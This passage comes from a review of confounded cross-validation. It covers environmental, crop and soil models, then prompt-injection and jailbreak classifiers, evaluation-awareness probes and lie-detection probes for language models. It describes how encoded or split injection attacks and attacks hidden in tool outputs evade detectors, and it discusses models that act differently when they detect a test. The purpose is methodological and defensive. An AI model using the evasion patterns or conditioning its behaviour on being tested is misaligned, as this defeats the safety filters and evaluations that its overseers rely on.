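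In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) then repeated the Amazon simulation with four sampling patterns: random, moderately clustered, strongly clustered, and confined to one part of the area so that the model had to predict a new region. Matched folds estimated the error reliably for the first three. For the new region, every form of cross-validation they tested underestimated the error, including matched folds and held-out blocks. Parts of that region had environments unlike any in the sample.

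For this situation they recommend reporting an *area of applicability* with the score. The analyst measures how much the predictors at each place on the map differ from those in the training data, and compares this with how much the test plots differed from the training plots during cross-validation. Places that differ more fall outside the area, and the score does not apply to them. Random folds produce a small area because their test plots nearly always have a similar plot in training. A high score from random folds may therefore be correct, but only for places much like the plots. In the simulation, restricting the map to this area brought the cross-validated error closer to the true error.

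Linnenbrink and colleagues agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate, but such samples are hard to get. National forest inventories would help to check biomass maps of Europe, but their protocols differ between countries and access is mostly restricted, according to *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data*. Map makers typically rely on whatever field data they can gather. For new maps of the Congo Basin, *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* describes models trained on about 825,000 one-hectare pixels from airborne laser surveys and cross-validated with ten compact regions as folds. Whether that test is too hard depends on how far the rest of the forest lies from the surveys.

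### Time, herds and family trees

Space is one of four structures for which Roberts and colleagues give rules. In each, some observations resemble one another more than they resemble the rest:

| Structure | What is alike | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Nearby places | Contiguous areas |
| Time | Successive years or days | Contiguous periods |
| Groups | Observations of one animal or herd | Whole animals or herds |
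| Ancestry | Closely related species | Whole branches of the family tree |

As with patients, random folds can give a fair estimate if the model will serve only the animals, places and times it was trained on. For other uses, Roberts and colleagues advise blocks at least as wide as the range of the autocorrelation, but no larger than necessary, since larger blocks force more extrapolation. Assigning many small blocks to each fold, as on a checkerboard, helps keep every environment in the training data.

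Ancestry matters because related species inherit similar traits. In a simulation of 50 species, body mass depended on latitude through a curve with three parameters, plus a deviation that related species shared. Roberts and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among eight curves of increasing complexity. Methods that ignored ancestry, including random folds, picked the right curve in only 12% to 18% of the simulations. They more often picked one that was too complex, because a flexible curve could fit the deviations that related species shared.

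Choosing the right level of grouping takes some knowledge of the subject. Roberts and colleagues tracked 43 female elk in Alberta by satellite and modelled which habitats they used. Random folds made the model look outstanding, but holding out whole animals lowered its score. Animals whose ranges overlap might also behave alike, so the researchers tried a stricter split that kept the ranges in different folds apart. The score did not fall further, which suggests the individual animal was the right level of grouping for these data.

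### Crop photographs that share a sensor reading

The finer level was enough for the elk, but not for the data examined in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (Kang, 2026). Some systems for diagnosing plant diseases combine a photograph of the leaf with readings of temperature, humidity or soil chemistry, and their developers report that the readings improve accuracy. One Korean dataset has 5,767 photographs from greenhouses, each with a series of sensor readings and one of 25 labels for crop, disease and severity, but there are only 780 different series. Almost every series shared by several photographs goes with a single disease, so the series identifies the greenhouse visit, and the visit indicates the disease.

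Kang trained random forests that never saw a photograph:

| Input | Random split | Each series kept on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 0.885 | 0.653 |
| Date and time of the photograph | 0.899 | 0.595 |
| None (always the most frequent class) | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The scores are macro-F1. Keeping each series on one side of the split removes the exact matches and lowers the sensor classifier's score by 0.23, to 0.653. A classifier with only the date and time still reaches 0.595, so the 0.653 may not show that greenhouse conditions predict disease. The 780 series come from 64 dates, about 12 per date, so a held-out series usually has others from the same day in the training data. If readings from one day resemble each other, the classifier can still recognise the day.

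Holding out whole dates would remove four of the 25 classes from training altogether, because they were photographed on a single date, just as holding out a study would have removed gene labels in the mouse collection. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones also fails, because only one month has more than one disease to tell apart, and it has 35 photographs. The share of the 0.653 that comes from the date is therefore unknown.

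A published system that combined photographs and readings reported a macro-F1 of 0.904 on its own split of this dataset. A model given only the date and time scores 0.910 on the same test images. The published system may have learned more than the date and time, but its score isn't evidence that it did.

A second Korean dataset, with 274,000 images from 24 farms, shows the problem with holding out groups that are too coarse. Holding out whole farms removes every shared sensor reading, but then only 72.6% of the test images show a combination of crop, plant part and disease that also occurs in training. The rest test whether the model can recognise combinations it has never seen. Holding out dates instead keeps every combination covered, though 7.2% of the test images still have a sensor reading that also occurs in training. Kang used held-out dates for the main test. An image-only network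 scored 0.823 on a random split, 0.762 on held-out dates and 0.323 on held-out farms. In the farm test, however, training covered only 35.1% of the test images' combinations, so the score is weak evidence of how the network would do on a new farm with familiar diseases.

### Soil tests under three kinds of fold

Comparing several levels shows how much each one matters. Youwai, Phutthananon and Kongkitkul (2026) did this in civil engineering, in *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines*. Before building an embankment, engineers compact samples of the soil in a laboratory to find the highest density it can reach. The test takes about a working day, so they would like to predict the result from routine soil measurements. Youwai and colleagues pooled 2,854 tests from six public sources and sorted them by origin into 162 groups, such as a publication,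 a site or a US state. They then scored the same models with three kinds of fold.

| Folds | TabPFN | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.791 |
| Whole groups held out | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.717 |
| Whole sources held out | 0.520 | 0.392 | 0.577 |

The figures are R² for density. TabPFN is a network pre-trained on artificial tables that uses the training records as context instead of fitting new weights. Under random folds, 96.6% of the test records have another record from their group in training, and 40.1% have one with identical inputs. The loss of about 0.10 under grouped folds comes from the soil, laboratory and reporting habits that records in a group share. Merging records with identical inputs lowered R² by only 0.005, and random and grouped folds both train on about 2,283 records, so neither the copies nor a smaller training set is the main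 cause.

How the folds are chosen also affects which model looks best. The three models are within 0.03 of each other under random folds and within 0.01 under grouped folds. With whole sources held out, they differ by up to 0.19, and the neural network goes from worst to best.

The lowest row is partly a test of extrapolation. All 101 tests with a non-standard compaction effort come from one source, so holding it out leaves no soil compacted that way in the training data. The boosted trees then predicted that source less accurately than its own mean would have, with an R² of −0.49. Another source supplies 69% of all records, so holding it out leaves only 878 for training. An engineer whose soil and method resemble those in the corpus can expect better results than this row suggests.

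For a new laboratory, though, Youwai and colleagues regard the drop as a lower bound, because they had selected and harmonised all six sources themselves. The grouped folds don't show how the model would perform on a new laboratory's tests either. In the largest source, each group is a whole state, and every state took part in the same testing programme with the same protocol, so holding one out tests the model on new soil but not on new laboratory practice. Answering the engineer's question would require splitting the data by laboratory, but none of the sources publishes which laboratory ran each test.

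## Classifiers of malicious prompts across datasets

Youwai and colleagues pooled six sources of soil tests and saw accuracy drop when they held out a whole source. Developers of security filters for language models also pool data from several sources. These filters are classifiers that label each prompt, the text a model receives, as malicious or benign before the model responds to it. Some malicious prompts ask for harmful help, and others try to make the model ignore the instructions of the company that runs it. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the hostile instructions are in an email, web page or database record that the model reads while doing a task for a user.

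Training this classifier requires many malicious and benign examples. Developers usually take the malicious ones from public collections of attacks and the benign ones from collections of ordinary requests or office emails. Each dataset is a group, with its own typical length, layout and subject matter. Many contain only one class, as the first COVID-19 collections did, so a classifier that recognises the dataset can predict the label from that alone.

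### Seventeen datasets, eleven with a single label

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the usual scores. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same set-up, which left 17. Six contain only malicious prompts, five only benign ones, and six both. Based on the paper's class counts, ranking prompts only by their dataset's share of malicious examples would give an AUC of about 0.97.

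Fomin's classifiers are *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Fomin ran each prompt through four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen-3.5 models) and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, then fitted a logistic regression to them, weighting both classes equally.

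On Llama-3.1-8B, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets. But those test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so the similar result does not show that the classifier would do as well on prompts from other sources. Fomin also used *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, which holds out each dataset in turn and trains on the rest. The AUC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912.

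The other models also performed worse on held-out datasets. Each had a cross-validated AUC of at least 0.998, but the held-out AUC was 0.920 for Gemma, 0.845 for the larger Qwen model and 0.829 for the smaller one. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models. The held-out scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer of the network to read by average held-out accuracy, so the test datasets influenced the choice.

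The table compares accuracy on each dataset's official test set with accuracy on that dataset when it was left out of training. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Official test set | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
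| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Detection rates varied even more on the datasets without an official test set. The Llama probe detected 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, though both datasets consist of direct requests for harmful help. It detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

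Jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table, but a classifier that only recognised the dataset would be right on about 50% of its prompts, so single-class datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Fomin restricted the comparison to the datasets with both classes, leaving out BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and the gap was still 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 for individual datasets. Prompts from one dataset often share templates and phrasing, so a random split also puts related prompts in both the training and test sets. The people who compiled the datasets may also have defined "malicious" differently, in which case some of the errors on a held-out dataset would reflect that disagreement.

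Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin labelled a prompt malicious if the probe gave it a probability above 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. The probe also ranked prompts poorly on some datasets, which changing the threshold can't fix. Its AUC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard.

### Looking for the dataset inside the probe

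Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts using the raw activations and 96.6% using features extracted by a *sparse autoencoder*, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a long list of features that are easier for people to interpret, only a few of which are active at a time. Like Rafferty and Rajan's similar result with chest radiographs, this shows only that a classifier could use the shortcut.

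Fomin therefore also looked at how the probe weights each feature. If w_j is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out, the *coefficient retention* of the feature is

r_j = minᵢ ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j ).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.00 in the full probe. Its weight stays between 1.80 and 2.10 when any dataset other than Jayavibhav is left out, but falls to 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06/2.00 = 0.03, so nearly all its weight depends on that dataset. Fomin found a feature with a retention of 0.03 that was active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so checking how well it separated the classes would not have revealed the problem.

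Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. A feature that correctly detects a certain kind of attack can also have low retention, because it will lose its weight if the only dataset containing that kind of attack is left out.

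Removing all the identified shortcuts lowered the average held-out AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin explains that other features take over because many of them carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because a probe that loses 14 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features can probably still recognise most datasets.

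### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Researchers have developed many methods for training a classifier on several sources so that it works on a new one. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out score (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a classifier that names the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
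| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving the categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. The adversarial method, which is related to the one Müller and Berens used on radiographs, raised the score on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Its results also varied with the random starting point.

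The second row helps to explain why the others failed. Deleting 16 random directions hardly changed the score (−0.02 points on average), so the loss of 1.75 points came from deleting directions that also matter for the label. The probe's weights confirm this, since 9.2% of their length lies within those 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. The effect on individual datasets was large, with detection rising by 21.4 points on a set of email attacks and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

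About 61% of the prompts come from datasets with a single label, so a method that removes information about which dataset a prompt came from also removes part of the label signal. ComBat had the same problem with fully confounded batches. Reweighting can't balance the labels within an all-malicious dataset, because there are no benign prompts to upweight.

### Controlling the wording

Fomin's experiments do not show which properties of the prompts the probes rely on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes rely on wording. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, so a prompt's source fully determined its label. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe with 99.5% accuracy on its own datasets detected 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 41.7%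 of AdvBench prompts, and some probes on other models detected almost none.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Classifying the prompts in these datasets therefore requires little understanding of harm.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the malicious prompts, replacing the harmful content with something harmless and keeping the grammar and length. The probes correctly classified these prompts as benign only 8% to 37% of the time. After a second rewrite, which kept the harmless content but changed the phrasing, they did so 83% to 100% of the time. The probes also flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

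The first rewrite reverses the usual link between phrasing and label, as the inverted test set does in the radiograph study, and it shows that the probes rely heavily on phrasing. The recovery after the second rewrite is less informative, because a probe that labels every prompt benign unless it has the phrasing of the malicious dataset would score just as well. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models can evidently distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, even though probes trained on these datasets do not pick up the distinction.

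In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of requests, written by language models and reviewed by hand. Each pair has one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic and in a similar form. The probes were trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Their AUCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test of harmful and harmless requests, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. At the threshold set during training, they still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones.

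Within a pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time, but they often scored a legitimate request about one dangerous topic above a harmful request about another. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests on the three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes could fit the original training data without using it.

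A matched test suits a filter for people who work on dangerous subjects, such as security analysts, but most users rarely send prompts like the legitimate ones in these pairs. Schwarz's probes rarely raised false alarms on a separate set of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, unlike those of Wang and colleagues. The two studies probed different parts of the network and set their thresholds differently, so probes vary in how readily they react to single words.

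### Holding out kinds of attack

A classifier can also read the prompt itself, without access to any activations. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, November 2026) describes a detector of this kind, trained on 4,212 of the 5,441 prompts in a synthetic dataset. Akhi placed malicious and benign instructions both inside and after a quoted document so that an instruction's position in the prompt would not be a confounder. A rule that used only position was right 54.4% of the time.

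On a random 90:10 split, the detector's accuracy was 100%. When Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of training (attacks disguised by an encoding, attacks split into pieces, and attacks in other languages), accuracy was 75.5%. Labelling everything malicious would have scored 66.0% on this test, because two thirds of its prompts are attacks. This 9.5-point gap understates how well the detector did, since its balanced accuracy works out at about 0.80, against 0.50 for labelling everything malicious.

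In the random split, 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. But repeated templates don't explain the drop, because the detector still caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on in the held-out test, which also used new documents and instructions. It caught 88% of the split attacks but only 18% of the encoded ones. The 75.5% is an average over easy and hard cases, so it would change if the test contained fewer encoded attacks.

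Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised the score, while adding more data of the old kinds or using a larger network did not. Accuracy on the remaining encoded and split attacks, together with the benign prompts, rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The improvement carried over to attacks built from templates that the 24 examples had not used.

Akhi then wrote 200 more prompts in new encoded and split forms, half of them harmless. On the encoded prompts, the 24 examples had raised detection of attacks from 23% to 96%, but had also lowered the share of harmless prompts that the detector let through from 92% to 9%. Every encoded example in the training data was an attack, so the detector had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack. This did not show up in the held-out test because that test contained no harmless encoded prompts either. A published detector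 that did much better on that test, with 93.6% accuracy, let through only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts.

### How much a held-out dataset can tell

The same objection applies to leaving out whole datasets, since the score only reflects the combinations of source and label that someone has collected. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated Fomin's test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. Five-fold cross-validation gave a simple linear probe an AUC of 0.998. With datasets held out, the five designs had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92.

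Accuracy varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 between held-out datasets, which David and colleagues contrast with 0.01 between random folds. The second figure seems to refer to the AUC, which they report as 99.80% ± 0.01%, so the comparison mixes two measures, but the two spreads would be far apart on any measure. With a standard deviation of 0.27, even an unweighted average over 29 datasets has a standard error of 0.05, and that calculation assumes the datasets were drawn at random from all the sources a filter might encounter, which they were not.

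Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both classes. The other 22 have no AUC, because they have no pairs of malicious and benign prompts to rank. They are scored by accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is the share of attacks caught in a malicious dataset and the share of prompts let through in a benign one. A probe that flagged everything would score 100% on a malicious dataset and 0% on a benign one. All five probes scored below 3% on a benign dataset of conversations in which a model uses software tools, probably because many of the tool conversations in the remaining datasets were attacks.

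Pooling the held-out predictions gives one AUC for the whole collection, but that AUC ranks scores from different probes against each other, as in the two-laboratory example. For one neural-network design, the pooled AUC was 0.747, while the average AUC within the mixed datasets was 0.844. Some of the gap between 0.996 and 0.912 in Fomin's main result may have the same cause.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, work around the missing AUCs by ranking each dataset's attacks against one shared pool of benign prompts. This gave a score for all nine of their datasets that contain attacks, only four of which also contain benign prompts. However, the attacks and benign prompts again come from different sources, so a probe can score higher by detecting differences in style. They used the measure to test a small change to the probe, appending a short instruction to classify the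 message and reading the activations after it. This raised the held-out AUC by up to about 4 points, and a version with the meaningless labels A and B did almost as well as one that named the real classes. David and Fomin do not claim that the change eliminates the gap between held-out and cross-validated AUC.

Leaving out datasets does remove one source of noise, since there is no random assignment to folds. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of software that codes facial expressions, recommends it partly for this reason. The study also lists how often each facial movement occurs in five datasets, and one movement occurs at a rate of 50% in one dataset and 12% in another. As in the two-laboratory example, part of any drop in accuracy will reflect such differences.

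Holding out one dataset at a time can still leave closely related prompts in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Datasets can also share a method of construction. When Fomin held out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had been helping the probe classify the other. A filter that will face new kinds of harmful requests should be tested by holding out related datasets together.

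### Fifteen detectors, three benchmarks

Someone choosing a filter may care more about which detector is best than about its exact score. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that the best type of detector changed with the test set, and that simple word-based models were sometimes competitive with much larger ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code, AgentDojo simulates an assistant doing office tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught, with each threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on that benchmark.

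| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Kendall's tau between the detector rankings was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 for AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 for BIPIA and τ-bench. With fifteen detectors, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero. An evaluator using only one of the three benchmarks could have picked or rejected PIGuard, depending on the benchmark.

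PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its published training data include 1,116 inputs from that benchmark. Liu scored it only on attacks from the half of BIPIA that was not used to train it, but those attacks appear in the same kinds of emails and tables as the ones it was trained on. A benchmark is an external test only for a detector whose developers did not train on it, and only two of the fifteen detectors came with enough information to check this.

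Liu also asked whether a detector needs to have seen the attacks themselves in training or the kind of text that surrounds them. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench's customer-service records, but only as short standalone prompts. In those records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs performed best in both simulations, although Liu found no text from any of the benchmarks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which have the same form as the test inputs.

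False alarms were more predictable. The detectors' false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%, and the detectors ranked similarly in the two simulations (tau = 0.67). Their rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on tool outputs. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. Developers can measure false positives on their own system's records without collecting attacks. Measuring detection is harder because attackers can adapt to the filter, so Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds.

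## Probes for evaluation awareness and lying

The probes in the last section classify prompts, but researchers also train probes to learn about the model itself. An *evaluation awareness* probe checks whether a model internally represents that it is being tested, and a lie-detection probe checks whether it is stating something false. Safety tests predict little if a model behaves differently when its activations indicate a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred too often to being tested.

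To train either kind of probe, a researcher needs examples of both classes and has to produce the difference between them, for instance by collecting test questions and ordinary requests, or by instructing a model to be honest or dishonest. Any other difference between the two sets is a confounder.

### Test questions that look like tests

Researchers usually take the test prompts from public benchmarks and the ordinary prompts from logs of chatbot conversations. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, which users' messages lack. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked which of the two a probe detects, the testing or the layout, using four sets of prompts:

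| Layout | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | Users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the users' messages 113, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions in length, which left 1,076 of each. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt.

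The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and users' messages, as in earlier work. A second probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Correct class | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
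| Users' messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Cross-validation with random folds of the usual training data would have given the standard probe nearly 100% accuracy. Its average accuracy over the four sets, weighted equally, is 51%, and the other probe's is 98%. Devbunova also rewrote users' messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe had learned the layout, so it classified almost none of these as tests.

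### Why four sets can separate two causes

Suppose a probe gives each prompt the score

s = a · c + b · f,

where c is 1 for a test and 0 for ordinary use, and f is 1 for a benchmark layout and 0 for free-form text. In the usual training data c equals f for every prompt, so s is either a + b or 0. A probe that responds only to testing (a = 1, b = 0) then gives exactly the same scores as one that responds only to layout (a = 0, b = 1). As with the fully confounded gene-expression batches, no split or subsample of these prompts can tell the two probes apart.

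A *crossed* or *factorial* design can, because it includes every combination of the two factors. If m(c, f) is the share of prompts in a combination that the probe classifies as tests, then

effect of testing = ½ · [m(1,1) − m(0,1) + m(1,0) − m(0,0)]

effect of layout = ½ · [m(1,1) − m(1,0) + m(0,1) − m(0,0)].

For the standard probe, testing has an effect of about 2 percentage points and layout about 97. For the probe trained on all four sets, testing has an effect of about 96 points and layout about 3.

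Those 96 points may not all come from detecting tests. All the ordinary prompts and none of the test prompts come from ShareGPT, so the second probe could have learned to recognise the source, like the classifiers that fail on held-out datasets. Among the prompts with a benchmark layout, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the ordinary ones and none of the tests, so the probe could also have learned to recognise its style. Devbunova scored this probe on a standard 80/20 split, which can put a user's message in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set, both with the same label.

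The dialogue openings make the source explanation more plausible, because the probe classified every one correctly even though an opening line without the question that follows it gives little sign of being part of a test. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use. A bare request for harmful help may not resemble a test, but this result does not support the idea that the second probe learned a general concept of testing. Devbunova studied one model with linear probes only, and does not claim that models lack a general representation of testing.

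### The same tasks in 36 framings

Researchers can avoid using different sources for training by keeping the task text the same and changing only a preamble. They subtract the average activations under an ordinary-use preamble from those under a test preamble and score new prompts along the resulting direction. Heidari and colleagues built directions from 16 pairs of preambles, which told the model, for example, that it was talking to an AI evaluator or to a real user. At the best layer, the directions separated honesty-test questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. They acknowledge that the questions and chats differ in topic, style and length, but think it unlikely that the direction mostly reflects such features, because the training pairs match. A prompt's score was hardly related to whether the model then mentioned being tested (absolute rank correlation below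 0.19).

Even with matched pairs of prompts, a probe's direction depends on how the prompts are worded. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six preambles that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then used all 36 pairings with byte-identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of preambles but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs of preambles had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

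The choice of preambles can change whether probe scores for evaluation awareness rise or fall with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the scores rise, while Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that they fall. Noël computed the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the preambles, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Both published correlations lie within that range. A preamble about an oversight team watching the session gave +0.94 when Noël contrasted it with one about an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 with one about a private chat.

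Correlations over four models are usually mostly noise, but when Noël split the scoring prompts in half, each pair of preambles tended to give a similar slope on both halves (a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the halved sample). The sign also varied with the preambles in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one pair of preambles, reliability is 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.8 is the conventional standard. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited preambles would raise it to 0.54. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, a comparison needs about nine pairs of preambles, but the published studies used one.

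The prompts that both studies used for scoring are also confounded. About 200 of the 400 prompts are tests in the form of multiple-choice questions, and the rest are real requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.994 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation. When Noël kept identical texts in the same fold, the AUC fell only to 0.993, because only five texts were repeats.

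Noël randomly swapped the two sides of each training pair to make directions that carried no information about testing, then scored them. In eight comparisons with Manek's results, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Manek's main claim, that the layer with the highest score shifts with model size, is also hard to establish, because resampling the prompts typically moved that layer across 26% of the network. The correlation reported by Chaudhary and colleagues changed less, falling only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer, but Noël could not run the swapped-label check on their models.

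Directions from paired preambles also transfer poorly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures how well several such directions predict whether a model will write a particular marker. Their median AUCs across four sets of prompts were between 0.45 and 0.56, although one direction reached 0.931 on a single set.

### Eight lie detectors under stress

Many lie detectors learn from paired instructions too. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher writes a true statement as the model's reply, such as one about the size of the blue whale, after a system prompt (a standing instruction) to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researcher then trains a logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart from the model's activations over all but the last five tokens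 of the statement. The statement is the same in both conditions, so the system prompt alone determines the label.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of statements explained 2.5%. On one set of lies about known facts, probes trained with the usual prompts had an AUC of 0.374, below chance, while probes trained with prompts about lying under pressure had an AUC of 0.697. They conclude that deception takes several forms and that each needs its own probe. But the same pattern would appear if each pair of prompts introduced its own confounders.

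von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for those confounders. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. To collect lies, they had three models answer 1,486 questions in the role of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The true answers came from the same models under a "helpful assistant" prompt. The system prompt again gives away the label, so in a second version they placed both answers after the character's prompt.

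They also built three tests in which a suspected confounder always points to the false answer:

- **Likelihood.** A game rewards false answers until the model is more likely to give a false one than a true one.
- **Belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Obedience.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, for instance. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

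The table gives AUCs for eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each row describes what the probe learned from.

| Training material | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
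| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to be truthful or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
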